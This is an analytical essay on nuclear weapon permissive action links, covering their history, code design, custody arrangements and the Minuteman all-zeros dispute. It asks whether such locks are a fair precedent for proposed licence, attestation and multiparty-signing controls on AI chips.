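# Why nuclear weapon locks bind subordinates but not the owning state, and what follows for locks on AI chips

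## What a nuclear weapon lock does and whom it is meant to stop

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting PALs to its nuclear weapons in Europe after President Kennedy ordered it in 1962, and the American bombs stored there today still have them. A PAL lets a government station a weapon among people it does not wholly trust and still decide whether they can use it. Some people want similar controls built into AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. They cite PALs as a precedent because a chip could also go abroad in a form that works only with permission from elsewhere.

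The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a permissive action link (PAL) as any device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. PALs belong to what the department calls use control, the measures that let authorised people use a weapon and hinder everyone else. Safety devices, by contrast, keep a weapon from going off in a fire, a crash or a lightning strike, and are not designed to stop a determined human opponent. One such device responds only to a 24-bit signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. A PAL code has to be secret, but the pattern of this signal is not, as the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) points out in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

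### From the code to an armed weapon

The cycle starts when authorised staff set a code. Sandia National Laboratories, the US weapons laboratory that designs PALs, also builds the equipment for this. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes hardware and software, at headquarters and at bases in the field, that custodians use to recode, lock and unlock weapons. The field kit fits in a small suitcase. If the weapon can handle encryption, the code data stay encrypted throughout recoding. Recoding limits the damage from a leaked code, because the old code no longer unlocks the weapon.

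Higher headquarters then keeps the code from the people who have the weapon. Bellovin says PAL codes are nonetheless fairly widely distributed, and that air force bases hold encrypted copies. He supposes that the message authorising use could carry the key that decrypts them, but the real procedure is secret.

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes two channels of orders for a bomb that an allied aircraft would deliver. NATO commanders authorise the allied unit to carry out the mission, and American commanders authorise the US unit guarding the bomb to transfer and release it. The US unit hands the bomb over only after a valid order has arrived through both channels. It keeps formal custody until it receives the release order, which normally arrives with the transfer order.

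Finally, someone enters the code, and the lock enables the circuitry that prepares the weapon for arming. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, American personnel unlock the weapon, and the host nation's pilots then have full control until delivery. Some safeguards remain, such as a sensor that keeps the arming circuit from working until the weapon has undergone the motion of a real launch or drop, but this does not stop a pilot who means to drop the bomb. Once the lock is open, the key holder (whoever has the secret that the lock needs) depends on the pilot's obedience, as commanders did before there were locks.

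### Other controls that go by the same name

Popular accounts often confuse PALs with the two-person rule, which governs people rather than devices. The US Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020 [Revised]* (2020) defines the rule as continuous watch over the material by at least two authorised people, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised step. The rule stops a lone individual, but it does little to stop two people who have agreed on a plan and nothing to stop a whole unit acting on orders from its own government. A PAL locks out a unit that lacks the code, however many of its members agree. The confusion is understandable because some older combination locks allowed a split code, with half for each of two people. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety*, a reference page from 1997, even describes the entry of two codes as part of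 how every PAL works, though the official definition of a PAL does not require it.

Strategic missiles and heavy bombers have coded controls of their own, which sit in the launch system or the aircraft. An intercontinental missile crew, for instance, needs a launch code from outside before it can launch. The 1996 manual of the US Department of Defense keeps the names apart: a PAL is a feature of the warhead, and the coded control on launching an intercontinental missile is the Positive Enable System. Other usage is looser. In the US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), "coded switch" is simply another term for a PAL. (The catalogue date is doubtful, since the text mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.)

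In a much-repeated account, Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear security, wrote that the unlock code was 00000000 for about fifteen years, until 1977. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a story about PALs in a passage on American weapons in Europe, but Bellovin places the zeros on strategic missiles based in the United States. The code's length supports Bellovin's version, since the published code lengths for electromechanical and electronic PALs are four, six and twelve digits, not eight. The Air Force told a House committee that it had never used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Even if Blair is right about the missiles, the story is weak evidence about the bombs in Europe.

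The president reportedly carries a card known as the "biscuit" at all times, according to the Congressional Research Service. It bears codes unique to the president, who uses them to prove to officers at the Pentagon that an order is genuine, not to unlock a weapon. The "football", the case that travels with the president, holds no PAL codes either, according to Bellovin.

### Code lengths and the odds of a guess

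Enough is public about PALs to sort them into categories. The table takes code lengths and lockouts from the Nuclear Weapon Archive's list, and information on disablement from other open sources. That list has no category E.

| Category | Code | Limit on tries | What happens to the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | None published | No disablement published |
| A | 4 digits | None published | No disablement published |
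| B | 4 digits | Later versions only | Lockout until reset |
| C | 6 digits, one code | Yes | Lockout |
| D | 6 digits, several codes | Yes | Lockout; a separate code can disable the weapon |
| F | 12 digits, several codes | Yes | Lockout and disablement |

The letters run roughly from older to newer, but old locks stayed in service for a long time. Bellovin notes that in 1981 half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

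A lockout leaves the weapon intact, and the people responsible for it can reset the lock, but a disabled weapon needs repair or rebuilding before anyone, including its owner, can use it. Some American weapons have dedicated disablement systems alongside the PAL. The US Department of Defense describes a command disablement system, which a person deliberately sets off to make the warhead inoperable without violence, and an active protection system, which senses an attempt to get at critical components and automatically damages or destroys them.

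How much protection does the code itself give? A code of k decimal digits has 10^k possible values. Suppose that the staff who set it chose at random, and that an intruder gets t tries and never repeats one. The chance that one of the tries is right is then

t / 10^k.

Five tries at a six-digit code have a 5 in a million chance of success. Five is only an illustration, as the real limits are not public. The same five tries would have a 1 in 2,000 chance against a four-digit code and a 5 in a trillion chance against a twelve-digit code. Having several valid codes helps the intruder a little, because the chance rises to about n × t / 10^k for n valid codes, t tries and k digits. According to an old government list, category D has six unlocking codes, any of which allows arming, so five tries would have about a 30 in a million chance.

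The lock's protection depends on both assumptions, that the code is hard to guess and that the number of tries is limited. If the staff pick a code that everybody knows, such as a row of zeros, one try is enough. If there is no limit on tries, someone with enough time can try every code. At ten seconds a try (again only to illustrate), trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 28 hours, and trying all the six-digit codes would take about 116 days. This is presumably why the later designs have both longer codes and a limit on tries.

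If the code is random and the lock limits the number of attempts, guessing is almost hopeless, and a longer code would add very little security. An intruder who had the weapon and plenty of time would study the device instead. Whether the lock holds therefore depends on who has the weapon, for how long, and with what skills and equipment.

American doctrine treats locks at least partly as a means of delay. The handbook definition states that a PAL will "preclude" arming, but the US Department of Defense's 1996 manual states only that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and the department's 2020 glossary uses "prevent or delay" for use control as a whole. The American security standard for nuclear weapons is first to deny unauthorised access and, if that fails, to do whatever is necessary to regain control of the weapon immediately. A lock that held for a few days could be enough under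 this standard, provided the owner is able and willing to retake the weapon.

### Whom the lock is meant to stop

Bellovin lists four groups the locks are meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who go rogue or act under pressure, and allies. Concern about allies was the original motive. According to Kristensen and colleagues, a congressional committee found in 1960 that some allied forces could launch American weapons on their own, particularly those loaded on aircraft standing alert.

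All four face the same lock without the code, but they differ in how long they could keep the weapon. American troops in the area would pursue terrorists who stole one. A rogue officer would have until superiors noticed. An allied government could surround a base on its own soil and perhaps hold it for weeks, and an enemy state that overran the base might take the weapon to its own laboratories. The published record does not show that one lock works equally well against all four, and there is no reason to expect that it would.

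The list does not include the American government. A president needs nobody's agreement to order the use of nuclear weapons, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A PAL makes it harder for anyone lower in the chain of command to use a weapon without that order, but it does not limit the president's power to give it.

### Who makes, owns, holds and hosts

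In ordinary speech, "having" a weapon or a chip can refer to several distinct roles. The maker designs and builds the object. The owner has legal title to it. The possessor has physical custody of it, whether or not it is the legal owner. The host state is the state where the object is located. The key holder may be any of these or someone else.

| Role | US bomb stored in Europe | Exported AI chip |
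|---|---|---|
| Maker | United States | A chip company |
| Owner | United States | The buyer, such as a cloud company |
| Possessor | US Air Force unit, until it hands the bomb to an aircrew | The buyer, or whoever runs its data centre |
| Host state | Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands or Turkey | The government of the country where the data centre stands |
| Key holder | United States | The chip company, or a regulator in the exporting state |

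In the nuclear column, one state fills every role except host, at least until the order to release. "Owning state" means the state that makes the weapon, has title to it and holds its codes. NATO describes American control and custody of these weapons as "absolute", and American troops exercise it on site. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 100 American bombs lay in underground vaults at six bases in five countries. At Kleine Brogel in Belgium, a US Air Force squadron secures and maintains the bombs, and would hand them to the Belgian air force if ordered to. At Incirlik in Turkey and Aviano in Italy, American aircraft would carry the bombs.

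American custody was looser during the Cold War. The United States kept at least one American custodian with the weapons at all times, but the host nation was responsible for their security. Although the weapons were formally in American possession, American control at some sites was rather weak in practice. The lock mattered more in those years than it does at a base with a full American squadron, where an ally would have to get past the guards before needing the code.

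People often call the European arrangement "dual key" because both the United States and the host country have to authorise use. Only the United States holds the PAL code. The host's "key" is mostly its aircraft and pilots, which it can keep on the ground. The arrangement falls short of strict multiparty control, in which an action needs the approval of several independent key holders.

In the chip column, the roles are split among several parties. A company makes the chip, and a buyer owns and usually possesses it. One government has authority over the export, and another over the building where the chip runs. No troops from the exporting state guard the chip. If the buyer rents out the chip's computing power, there is also a remote user who neither owns nor possesses the chip. It is also undecided who would hold the key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the main proposal for such controls,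 from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), leaves open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the permissions on which a chip depends.

### What the proposed chip mechanisms do

Engineers call this kind of function a hardware-enabled mechanism. It is built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) and reports or limits where or how someone uses the chip. Three such mechanisms recur in the debate, and they differ considerably in how much power they give the key holder.

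Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of T milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 × T / 2 kilometres away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit, and using several servers in different places can narrow the area further. A dishonest host can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless the secret key has left the chip. Location verification does not stop a chip from working, so a chip in the wrong country keeps running until somebody acts on the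 information.

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to run at full speed, or in some cases to run at all. In the design that CNAS outlines, a security module on the chip checks for a valid licence, specific to that chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The proposal compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. A PAL stays locked for the whole life of the weapon unless there is an order to use it, while a licensed chip runs every day and needs the key holder's continuing consent. The key holder can therefore cause harm just by not renewing the licence. A kill switch, a function that lets an outside party disable a device remotely, can also stop a chip, but it needs a command to get through, and a host could block that command by cutting the connection. Cutting the connection to a licensed chip also prevents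 renewal, so the chip stops or slows down once its licence expires.

Remote attestation is a chip's signed report on its own state. Another party sends a challenge, and the chip returns a measurement of the firmware and software it is running, signed with a key that only that chip has. The other party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved version. Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, according to CNAS. The proposal would extend the idea to claims about use, such as how much computation went into training a particular AI model, without the user revealing the data or code. Like location verification, attestation stops nothing unless someone ties it to a licence or a penalty. The report is also reliable only if the signing key stays secret, and that key sits inside hardware in the possessor's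 hands.

It therefore matters what happens when the possessor interferes with the chip. Tamper resistance is the ability to withstand physical or electronic interference. Tamper evidence shows afterwards that interference took place, but does not prevent it. CNAS recommends tamper evidence as the more feasible next step, and considers that it could be enough where someone can physically inspect the chips from time to time. If the chips are in a foreign data centre, an inspector needs the host state's permission to enter the building.

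## The case that nuclear locks are a precedent for AI chips

People who want locks in AI chips have to explain why anyone would accept such a drastic measure, and one of their answers is the precedent of PALs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses a rule under which a very large training run (the computation that produces an AI model) could start only after several parties had approved it. The paper, which has nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, describes this as distributing a metaphorical "start switch". The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The chips would run the job only once all the parties had signed it cryptographically.

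They admit that this looks drastic when governments hardly regulate AI research, but reply that nuclear weapons already have similar mechanisms, called PALs. They argue for putting the control in hardware because it then stays with the chip and keeps working whoever owns it, and because a modern chip is hard to modify after it leaves the factory. They hope this would make the control difficult and expensive to circumvent, even for an untrustworthy owner.

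Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and write that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They also disagree with one another about which of the paper's ideas are desirable. A signature rule could spread power, because no lone actor could start a run that put everyone else at risk, but it could also give enormous power to each party with a veto. They point out that well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects before, including some that would have advanced the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve.

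The signatories also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and the developer may not want to tell them. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that a run stays below some limit without handing over the code.

### How several parties would sign a training run

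Sastry and colleagues leave most of the engineering open, but digital signatures are a mature technology and the outline is fairly clear. Each signatory has two mathematically linked keys. It signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A run might then start like this:

1. The chip maker builds the public keys of all the signatories into every chip.
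2. The developer writes a description of the run, including the software and the amount of computation. A standard mathematical function turns the description into a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the description.
3. The developer sends the fingerprint to the signatories, with whatever evidence they need to judge the run.
4. Each signatory that agrees signs the fingerprint, together with an expiry date or a one-off number so that the developer cannot reuse an old approval.
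5. The chips check the signatures and compare the fingerprint with the job they have actually received. If a signature is missing or the job is different, they do not start.

The last step is probably the hardest to engineer, because a large run uses thousands of chips and each one handles only its share of the work.

A rule that requires every signature is also fragile. Suppose each of five signatories answers 95% of requests in time, independently of the others. All five then answer in time for 0.95^5, or about 77%, of requests. If any three signatures are enough, the figure rises to about 99.9%, and blocking a run takes three parties rather than one. But requiring only three signatures gives weaker protection against stolen keys. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, again independently, the chance that enough keys are stolen to approve a run rises from 1 in 10 billion to about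 1 in 100,000.

Assuming independence makes both rules look better than they are, and the nuclear record gives a reason to distrust that assumption. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes how the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours in 2007, after crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded missiles with live warheads onto an aircraft. Five checks should have caught the error. The storage crew's schedule was out of date, the loading crew did not wait for the inspection, the inspectors did not look through the portholes that showed the warheads, nobody at the control centre checked the serial numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing with the live missiles. Anderson thinks the checks failed because people who share control rely on one another and slack off. Five regulators could do the same with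 a training run if each assumed that the others had read the evidence.

Nobody has built such a system. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Multiparty control of training runs gets the lowest rating, "speculative", and Ansari found no prototype of it. Ansari's open questions are how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. Delay is probably the least serious of these for training, since a large run takes weeks or months. It would matter more for running a finished model, where Sastry and colleagues also consider multiparty control for the riskiest cases.

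Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's primary authors, nevertheless repeated the idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), as one of several features that an alliance of chip-making states could require in new chips.

### Locks with a single key holder

Most proposals for a lock inside the chip can work with a single key holder, and they resemble a PAL more closely. They differ on who would hold the key. For CNAS's operating licence, it is the manufacturer or a regulator. Elsewhere in their paper, Sastry and colleagues have a regulator renew the licence and the chip producer administer it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the role to an unspecified "license provider" and measures a licence in computation rather than time. Each licence unlocks a set amount, after which the chip shuts down or slows until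 its operator obtains another. In another variant, the provider of the computing power authorises each chip periodically, and a chip that cannot confirm its status, perhaps because someone has moved it or tampered with it, disables itself.

The most detailed design, in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and uses it up as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks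 of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

In Petrie's design, the authoriser holds the private key, away from the chip. Petrie treats the choice of authoriser as outside the paper's scope, suggesting only domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. The key could also be split among several holders who must act together, mainly to protect against theft. Ansari describes a related design in which an operating licence needs the approval of all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments. That design belongs with hardware that rival states could inspect together, such as the tamper-proof enclosure in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

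*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, argues that whoever holds the licence-signing key that a chip accepts is the governing authority, whatever the official arrangements. This seems right, since two identical chips could serve quite different policies if a company held the key to one and a foreign government held the key to the other.

These single-key designs are only slightly further along than multiparty signing. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. According to Ansari, it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of hardware-enabled monitoring and restriction as "low", which on its scale means that no working prototype exists.

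### What PALs add to the argument

CNAS argues mainly from commercial precedents. iPhones already stop users from installing unauthorised apps, many video games rely on a security chip to prevent cheating, and some companies sell hardware with operating licences. Ansari gives the example of Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features of a processor. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) adds that variants of these mechanisms are common in defence products. The nuclear precedent Tim Fist of CNAS (2024) cites is the network of seismometers that detects underground tests. That is a good precedent for location verification and other kinds of reporting, but not for locks, because seismometers cannot prevent a test.

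CNAS concedes that the designers of the commercial examples did not usually have to worry about a well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand, whereas the designers of PALs did. Anderson puts the number of American weapons then dispersed to NATO commands at 7,000, and Kennedy's order covered them whether American or allied forces had custody. The government fitted the locks at modest cost and over its own military's objections, though slowly. Bellovin notes that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974. If a government could do this with 1960s technology, to weapons on which it thought its survival might depend, it is hard to argue that nobody would ever put a remote lock on a strategically vital device.

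The designs are also similar in where they keep the secret. Bellovin concludes from the published literature that the vital secret of a PAL is not inside the device, so someone who takes it apart does not learn how to arm the weapon. Petrie's main design has the same property, because the chip contains only the public key, which can check a licence but cannot create one. This is an advantage over location verification and attestation, which both depend on a secret key inside the chip. The possessor might still find a way round the lock without learning the secret, and the similarity between the designs does not show whether that is possible.

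Managing thousands of keys was a problem for the nuclear planners too. Anderson describes a worry that technicians who opened a weapon for maintenance might learn its code, so the weapons could not all share one. One answer was to give each small batch its own code. The president was to have a single "universal unlock" message, which the system had to translate into many separate codes without letting anyone derive the universal code from one weapon's code. From the 1960s the president also needed to be able to release only some weapons, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany.

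A licensing authority for chips would face much the same task, and Petrie likewise recommends different keys for different batches, so that one stolen key does not unlock every chip. Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that this is manageable for thousands of devices under military discipline, but Petrie's calculations assume a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day.

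PALs also made it possible to station weapons in places that would otherwise have been too risky. Locks on chips could likewise let governments allow exports that they now forbid. CNAS suggests that the US Department of Commerce could grant export licences based on a device's security features. Belfield similarly suggests that states could sell chips with built-in limits on networking to countries that they would not trust with normal ones. A locked chip might be worth having for a buyer who could not otherwise get one at all.

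### Several signatories or one code

The weak point in this argument is its description of PALs. Sastry and colleagues write that PALs "require multiple authorized individuals in order to unlock nuclear weapons". That requirement is the two-person rule, which the US Department of Defense classes as procedural security. One person who has the whole code can open a PAL alone.

Ansari's comparison is closer, since it likens multiparty control to a "two-person rule" in nuclear launch protocols and does not mention PALs. At an American missile console, two officers must each turn a key. But both serve the same government and have received the same order, and each is there in case the other is deranged or disloyal. The parties signing off on a training run would be there because their interests differ, and an auditor, for example, would be useful only if it could disagree with the developer.

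Multiparty signing has a better nuclear precedent in what cryptographers call shared control. According to Anderson, American planners worried from the late 1970s that a Soviet strike might kill the president and everyone in the line of succession, leaving the weapons intact but locked. They responded with a backup system that let certain combinations of officials or commanders arm a weapon together.

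A better way to split a four-digit code between two officers is to give each a number, so that the last four digits of the sum are the code. If the code is 4071, one officer might get the random number 6238 and the other 7833, which add up to 14071. Neither number alone reveals anything about the code. If the code were cut in half instead, an officer with two of the digits would have only 100 possibilities left to try.

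In 1979 the cryptographers Blakley and Shamir independently found a more general method. Suppose any two cabinet ministers should be able to recover a code. The designer marks the code as a point on an axis, draws a random line through it, and gives each minister a different point on the line. Any two ministers can then reconstruct the line and find the code, while a minister acting alone learns nothing, because a single point is consistent with any code. With a plane instead of a line, recovery takes three people, and Anderson shows how to combine the two so that two ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals would be enough. Simmons's *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, written at Sandia, gives the general definition. The designer lists the groups that may act and sets the highest acceptable probability that any other group could recover the secret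 or start the action.

This work inspired threshold signatures, in which a set number of key holders must cooperate to sign. A chip lock with several signatories could use them directly. Businesses use them too, and Anderson gives the example of a rule that any two vice-presidents of an exchange can open its store of bitcoin. The mathematics of multiparty control is therefore sound, but its nuclear purpose was nearly the reverse of what Sastry and colleagues want. Shared control was meant to ensure that somebody could still fire the weapons, whereas requiring several signatures for a training run is meant to make it harder to start.

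All these office holders also belonged to one state. So did the three parties that Bellovin says watched over Soviet weapons: the military, the KGB and a political officer. The NATO arrangement involves two governments, but the host's veto comes from its control of the aircraft and pilots, not from the code. Apart from the shared command over the former Soviet arsenal in 1991, it is hard to find a nuclear case that resembles an international body or rival governments jointly holding a key. Neither Anderson nor Bellovin describes a PAL whose code two governments share.

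With the wording corrected, PALs give little support to the multiparty proposal that cites them, and somewhat more to operating licences and embedded off-switches. They show that a device can depend on a secret its possessor does not have, and that a government can run such a system for decades. But the codes came down a single American chain of command. Anderson maintains that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, worried most about an American officer acting alone, although the administration presented the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners. Such an officer already had a duty to obey the people who held the code, whereas a foreign company that buys chips owns them and has no such duty to the exporting government. The closest match is the domestic version that Sastry and colleagues mention, in which the regulator and the data centre are under the same law.

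## The case that the locks worked because the owning state wanted them

A sceptic can accept everything that PALs achieved and still object that they worked only because the owning state wanted them to. On this view, PALs are good evidence about how a government controls its own soldiers and the allies who host its weapons, but poor evidence about how anyone else could control a government.

The argument is easier to check as a test. A lock binds a party only if that party:

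1. does not have the secret that opens the lock,
2. cannot order anyone else to release the secret, and
3. cannot defeat or replace the lock within the time that matters.

In this sense, a lock binds someone if it stops them from using a device they want to use. An officer who would never fire without an order is already obedient, so the lock adds nothing. How long the lock must hold depends on who has the weapon. A pilot who takes off with a bomb has only the length of the flight to defeat the lock, but a government that has captured a weapon may have months.

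The test also assumes that someone with power over the device wants the lock to work. Someone has to choose a code that is hard to guess, keep it from the crews, change it if it leaks and repair the lock when it breaks. If no one with that power cares, the lock can stop binding anyone even if it is never attacked.

Most subordinates meet all three conditions. An American captain or a Belgian pilot does not know the code, has no authority over the headquarters that holds it, and would have little time before someone came to take the weapon back. The United States meets none of the conditions. Its staff generate the codes, its president can order their release, and its laboratories designed the locks and can replace them. A foreign government with a captured weapon may meet only some of them. It lacks the code but could have plenty of time, as Ukraine did with the Soviet weapons left on its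 territory in 1991.

### What Kennedy's advisers were worried about

In 1961 American officials worried mostly about nuclear weapons in allied hands. They feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one. President Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons assigned to NATO allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks.

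On 31 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked for urgent advice on controlling the weapons in Europe. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum sent to him that autumn, summarises the preliminary answer from a task force under General Partridge. The task force thought weapons meant for American forces were adequately safeguarded against seizure, but wanted stronger American custody of those meant for allied units. American field commanders already had orders not to fire without specific authority from the US commander in Europe. The "permissive link", then in development, would back up such orders with a combination lock, and the custodians would learn the combination only when someone authorised firing.

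The same task force also feared the opposite failure. It considered command posts and communications in Europe so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use. A lock would not prevent this and could make it worse.

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy on NATO, gave a reason for a president to want the locks that had little to do with madmen or thieves. He argued that without effective safeguards, the United States would find it harder to keep a conventional battle from escalating automatically into nuclear war, and harder to use nuclear weapons selectively if it decided to use them. Locks would therefore increase the president's own freedom of action, which gives an owning state a good reason to install them and keep them working.

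### Wiesner's four objectives

Kennedy made the decision in his order of 6 June 1962, National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) joins that order to a memorandum of 29 May from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on what locks were available, how soon and at what price.

Wiesner wrote that a permissive link could serve any of four objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

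1. to protect weapons from "an individual psychotic";
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to keep American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat;
4. to make sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures already gave some protection against a deranged individual, but that fully ensuring a seized weapon would be useless required developing a mechanism to destroy the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

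Wiesner took the best equipment available and assessed what it could achieve, rather than designing for one objective. He expected it to give "probably decisive" protection against deranged individuals, and to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. His review did not cover the legal and political requirements.

This fits the test closely. A deranged officer or a disobedient unit lacks the code and would not have the weapon for long. A foreign power that captured a weapon would also lack the code, but it could take the weapon away and work on it, and Wiesner would not vouch for the lock in that case. Later designs added mechanisms to disable the weapon, so the limit he described applies to the equipment of 1962, which is what Kennedy ordered.

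The equipment was fairly crude. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, recommended an electromechanical lock with a preset number for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles. Some bombs could not easily take this lock and would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap. The programme had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that was one of the hardest to lock. It was also the weapon most likely to be near an enemy or a panicking unit, because it might sit with troops at the front.

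### Five options and their cost

At Wiesner's request, the commission estimated dates and costs for five versions of a crash programme. These are the figures in the White House file, with costs in millions of dollars:

| Option | Weapons covered | Completed by | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
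| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | Option III, plus weapons for American forces assigned to NATO, except those on American delivery systems in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| V | Option IV, plus weapons for American forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

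Kennedy chose option V, the largest. The work was still unfinished in 1974. Some popular accounts say it was finished by September 1962, three months after the order, but that is nearly two years earlier than the commission estimated.

The choice gives some support to Ross Anderson's view that Wiesner was most worried about an American officer acting alone. Locking every weapon meant for allied forces would have cost $10.2 million. The other $13.2 million, or 56% of the total, went on weapons for American forces. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, instead traces the order to concerns about the host countries, and about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning a base before anyone could use or remove the weapons. Option V is consistent with both readings, since an enemy could overrun an American base as well as an allied one.

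On either reading, the locks were meant to keep out American officers, allied forces or enemy troops. Nobody in these papers proposed a lock that would restrain the president. The order also covered only the weapons in NATO commands, not the bombers and missiles based in the United States, where there was no host country to worry about.

Wiesner found the price so low that the decision could rest "solely" on policy. By Anderson's count of some 7,000 weapons to lock, the programme would have cost about $3,300 a weapon. If the hardware was cheap and already existed, the main thing missing had been a decision by someone with the authority to impose it.

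### The owner's way out

Commanders feared that a lock might leave them without a usable weapon in a war. Wiesner answered that any level of command could hold the number that opened the lock. In an emergency the American custodian in the field could have it, and the weapon would then "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". He made this point twice in a five-page memorandum.

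The lock therefore binds the custodian only until a single message gives him the code. He can then arm the weapon without any change to the hardware. Wiesner saw this as an advantage, and it probably made the order easier for the armed forces to accept. But it is the main difficulty for anyone who wants a lock to restrain the owning state, because the lock is designed to open when the state sends the code.

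The American government also opens locks before any crisis arises. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the PALs on warheads for silo-based and submarine-launched missiles are for transport and storage, and crews unlock them before fitting the warheads to the missile. After that, other controls guard against unauthorised use. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, argues more generally in a paper listed by the Institute for Security and Technology that every state at some stage cedes the ability to use its weapons, whoever holds formal authority, and that "the question is when". A PAL lets the state delay that moment, but the state still decides when it comes.

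### The missiles whose crews could unlock them

The Minuteman missiles show what happens when the people who run a lock do not want it. They were the land-based intercontinental missiles of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. NSAM 160 did not cover them, and the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locking them until a feasibility report was ready.

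Many generals disliked the idea of the locks, and Bellovin describes their resistance as largely political. Senior officers thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and they took his order as a sign that he distrusted the military.

*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts a conversation between Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, and Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968. McNamara said he had personally made sure that the Minuteman force got its locks, which he considered essential to central control. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had set the locks to all zeros and that every crew knew the combination. "Who the hell authorized that?" McNamara asked. Blair's explanation was that SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with an authorised one.

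The Air Force denied to Congress that the launch code had ever been 00000000, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) and other outlets reported. Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 manual, the code switches in the launch centre are set to 00000000 under normal conditions. In its launch checklist, a crew member turns a switch that enables the missiles, but there is no step for entering a code. The March 1978 version has such a step and is the first in the series to mention an unlock code.

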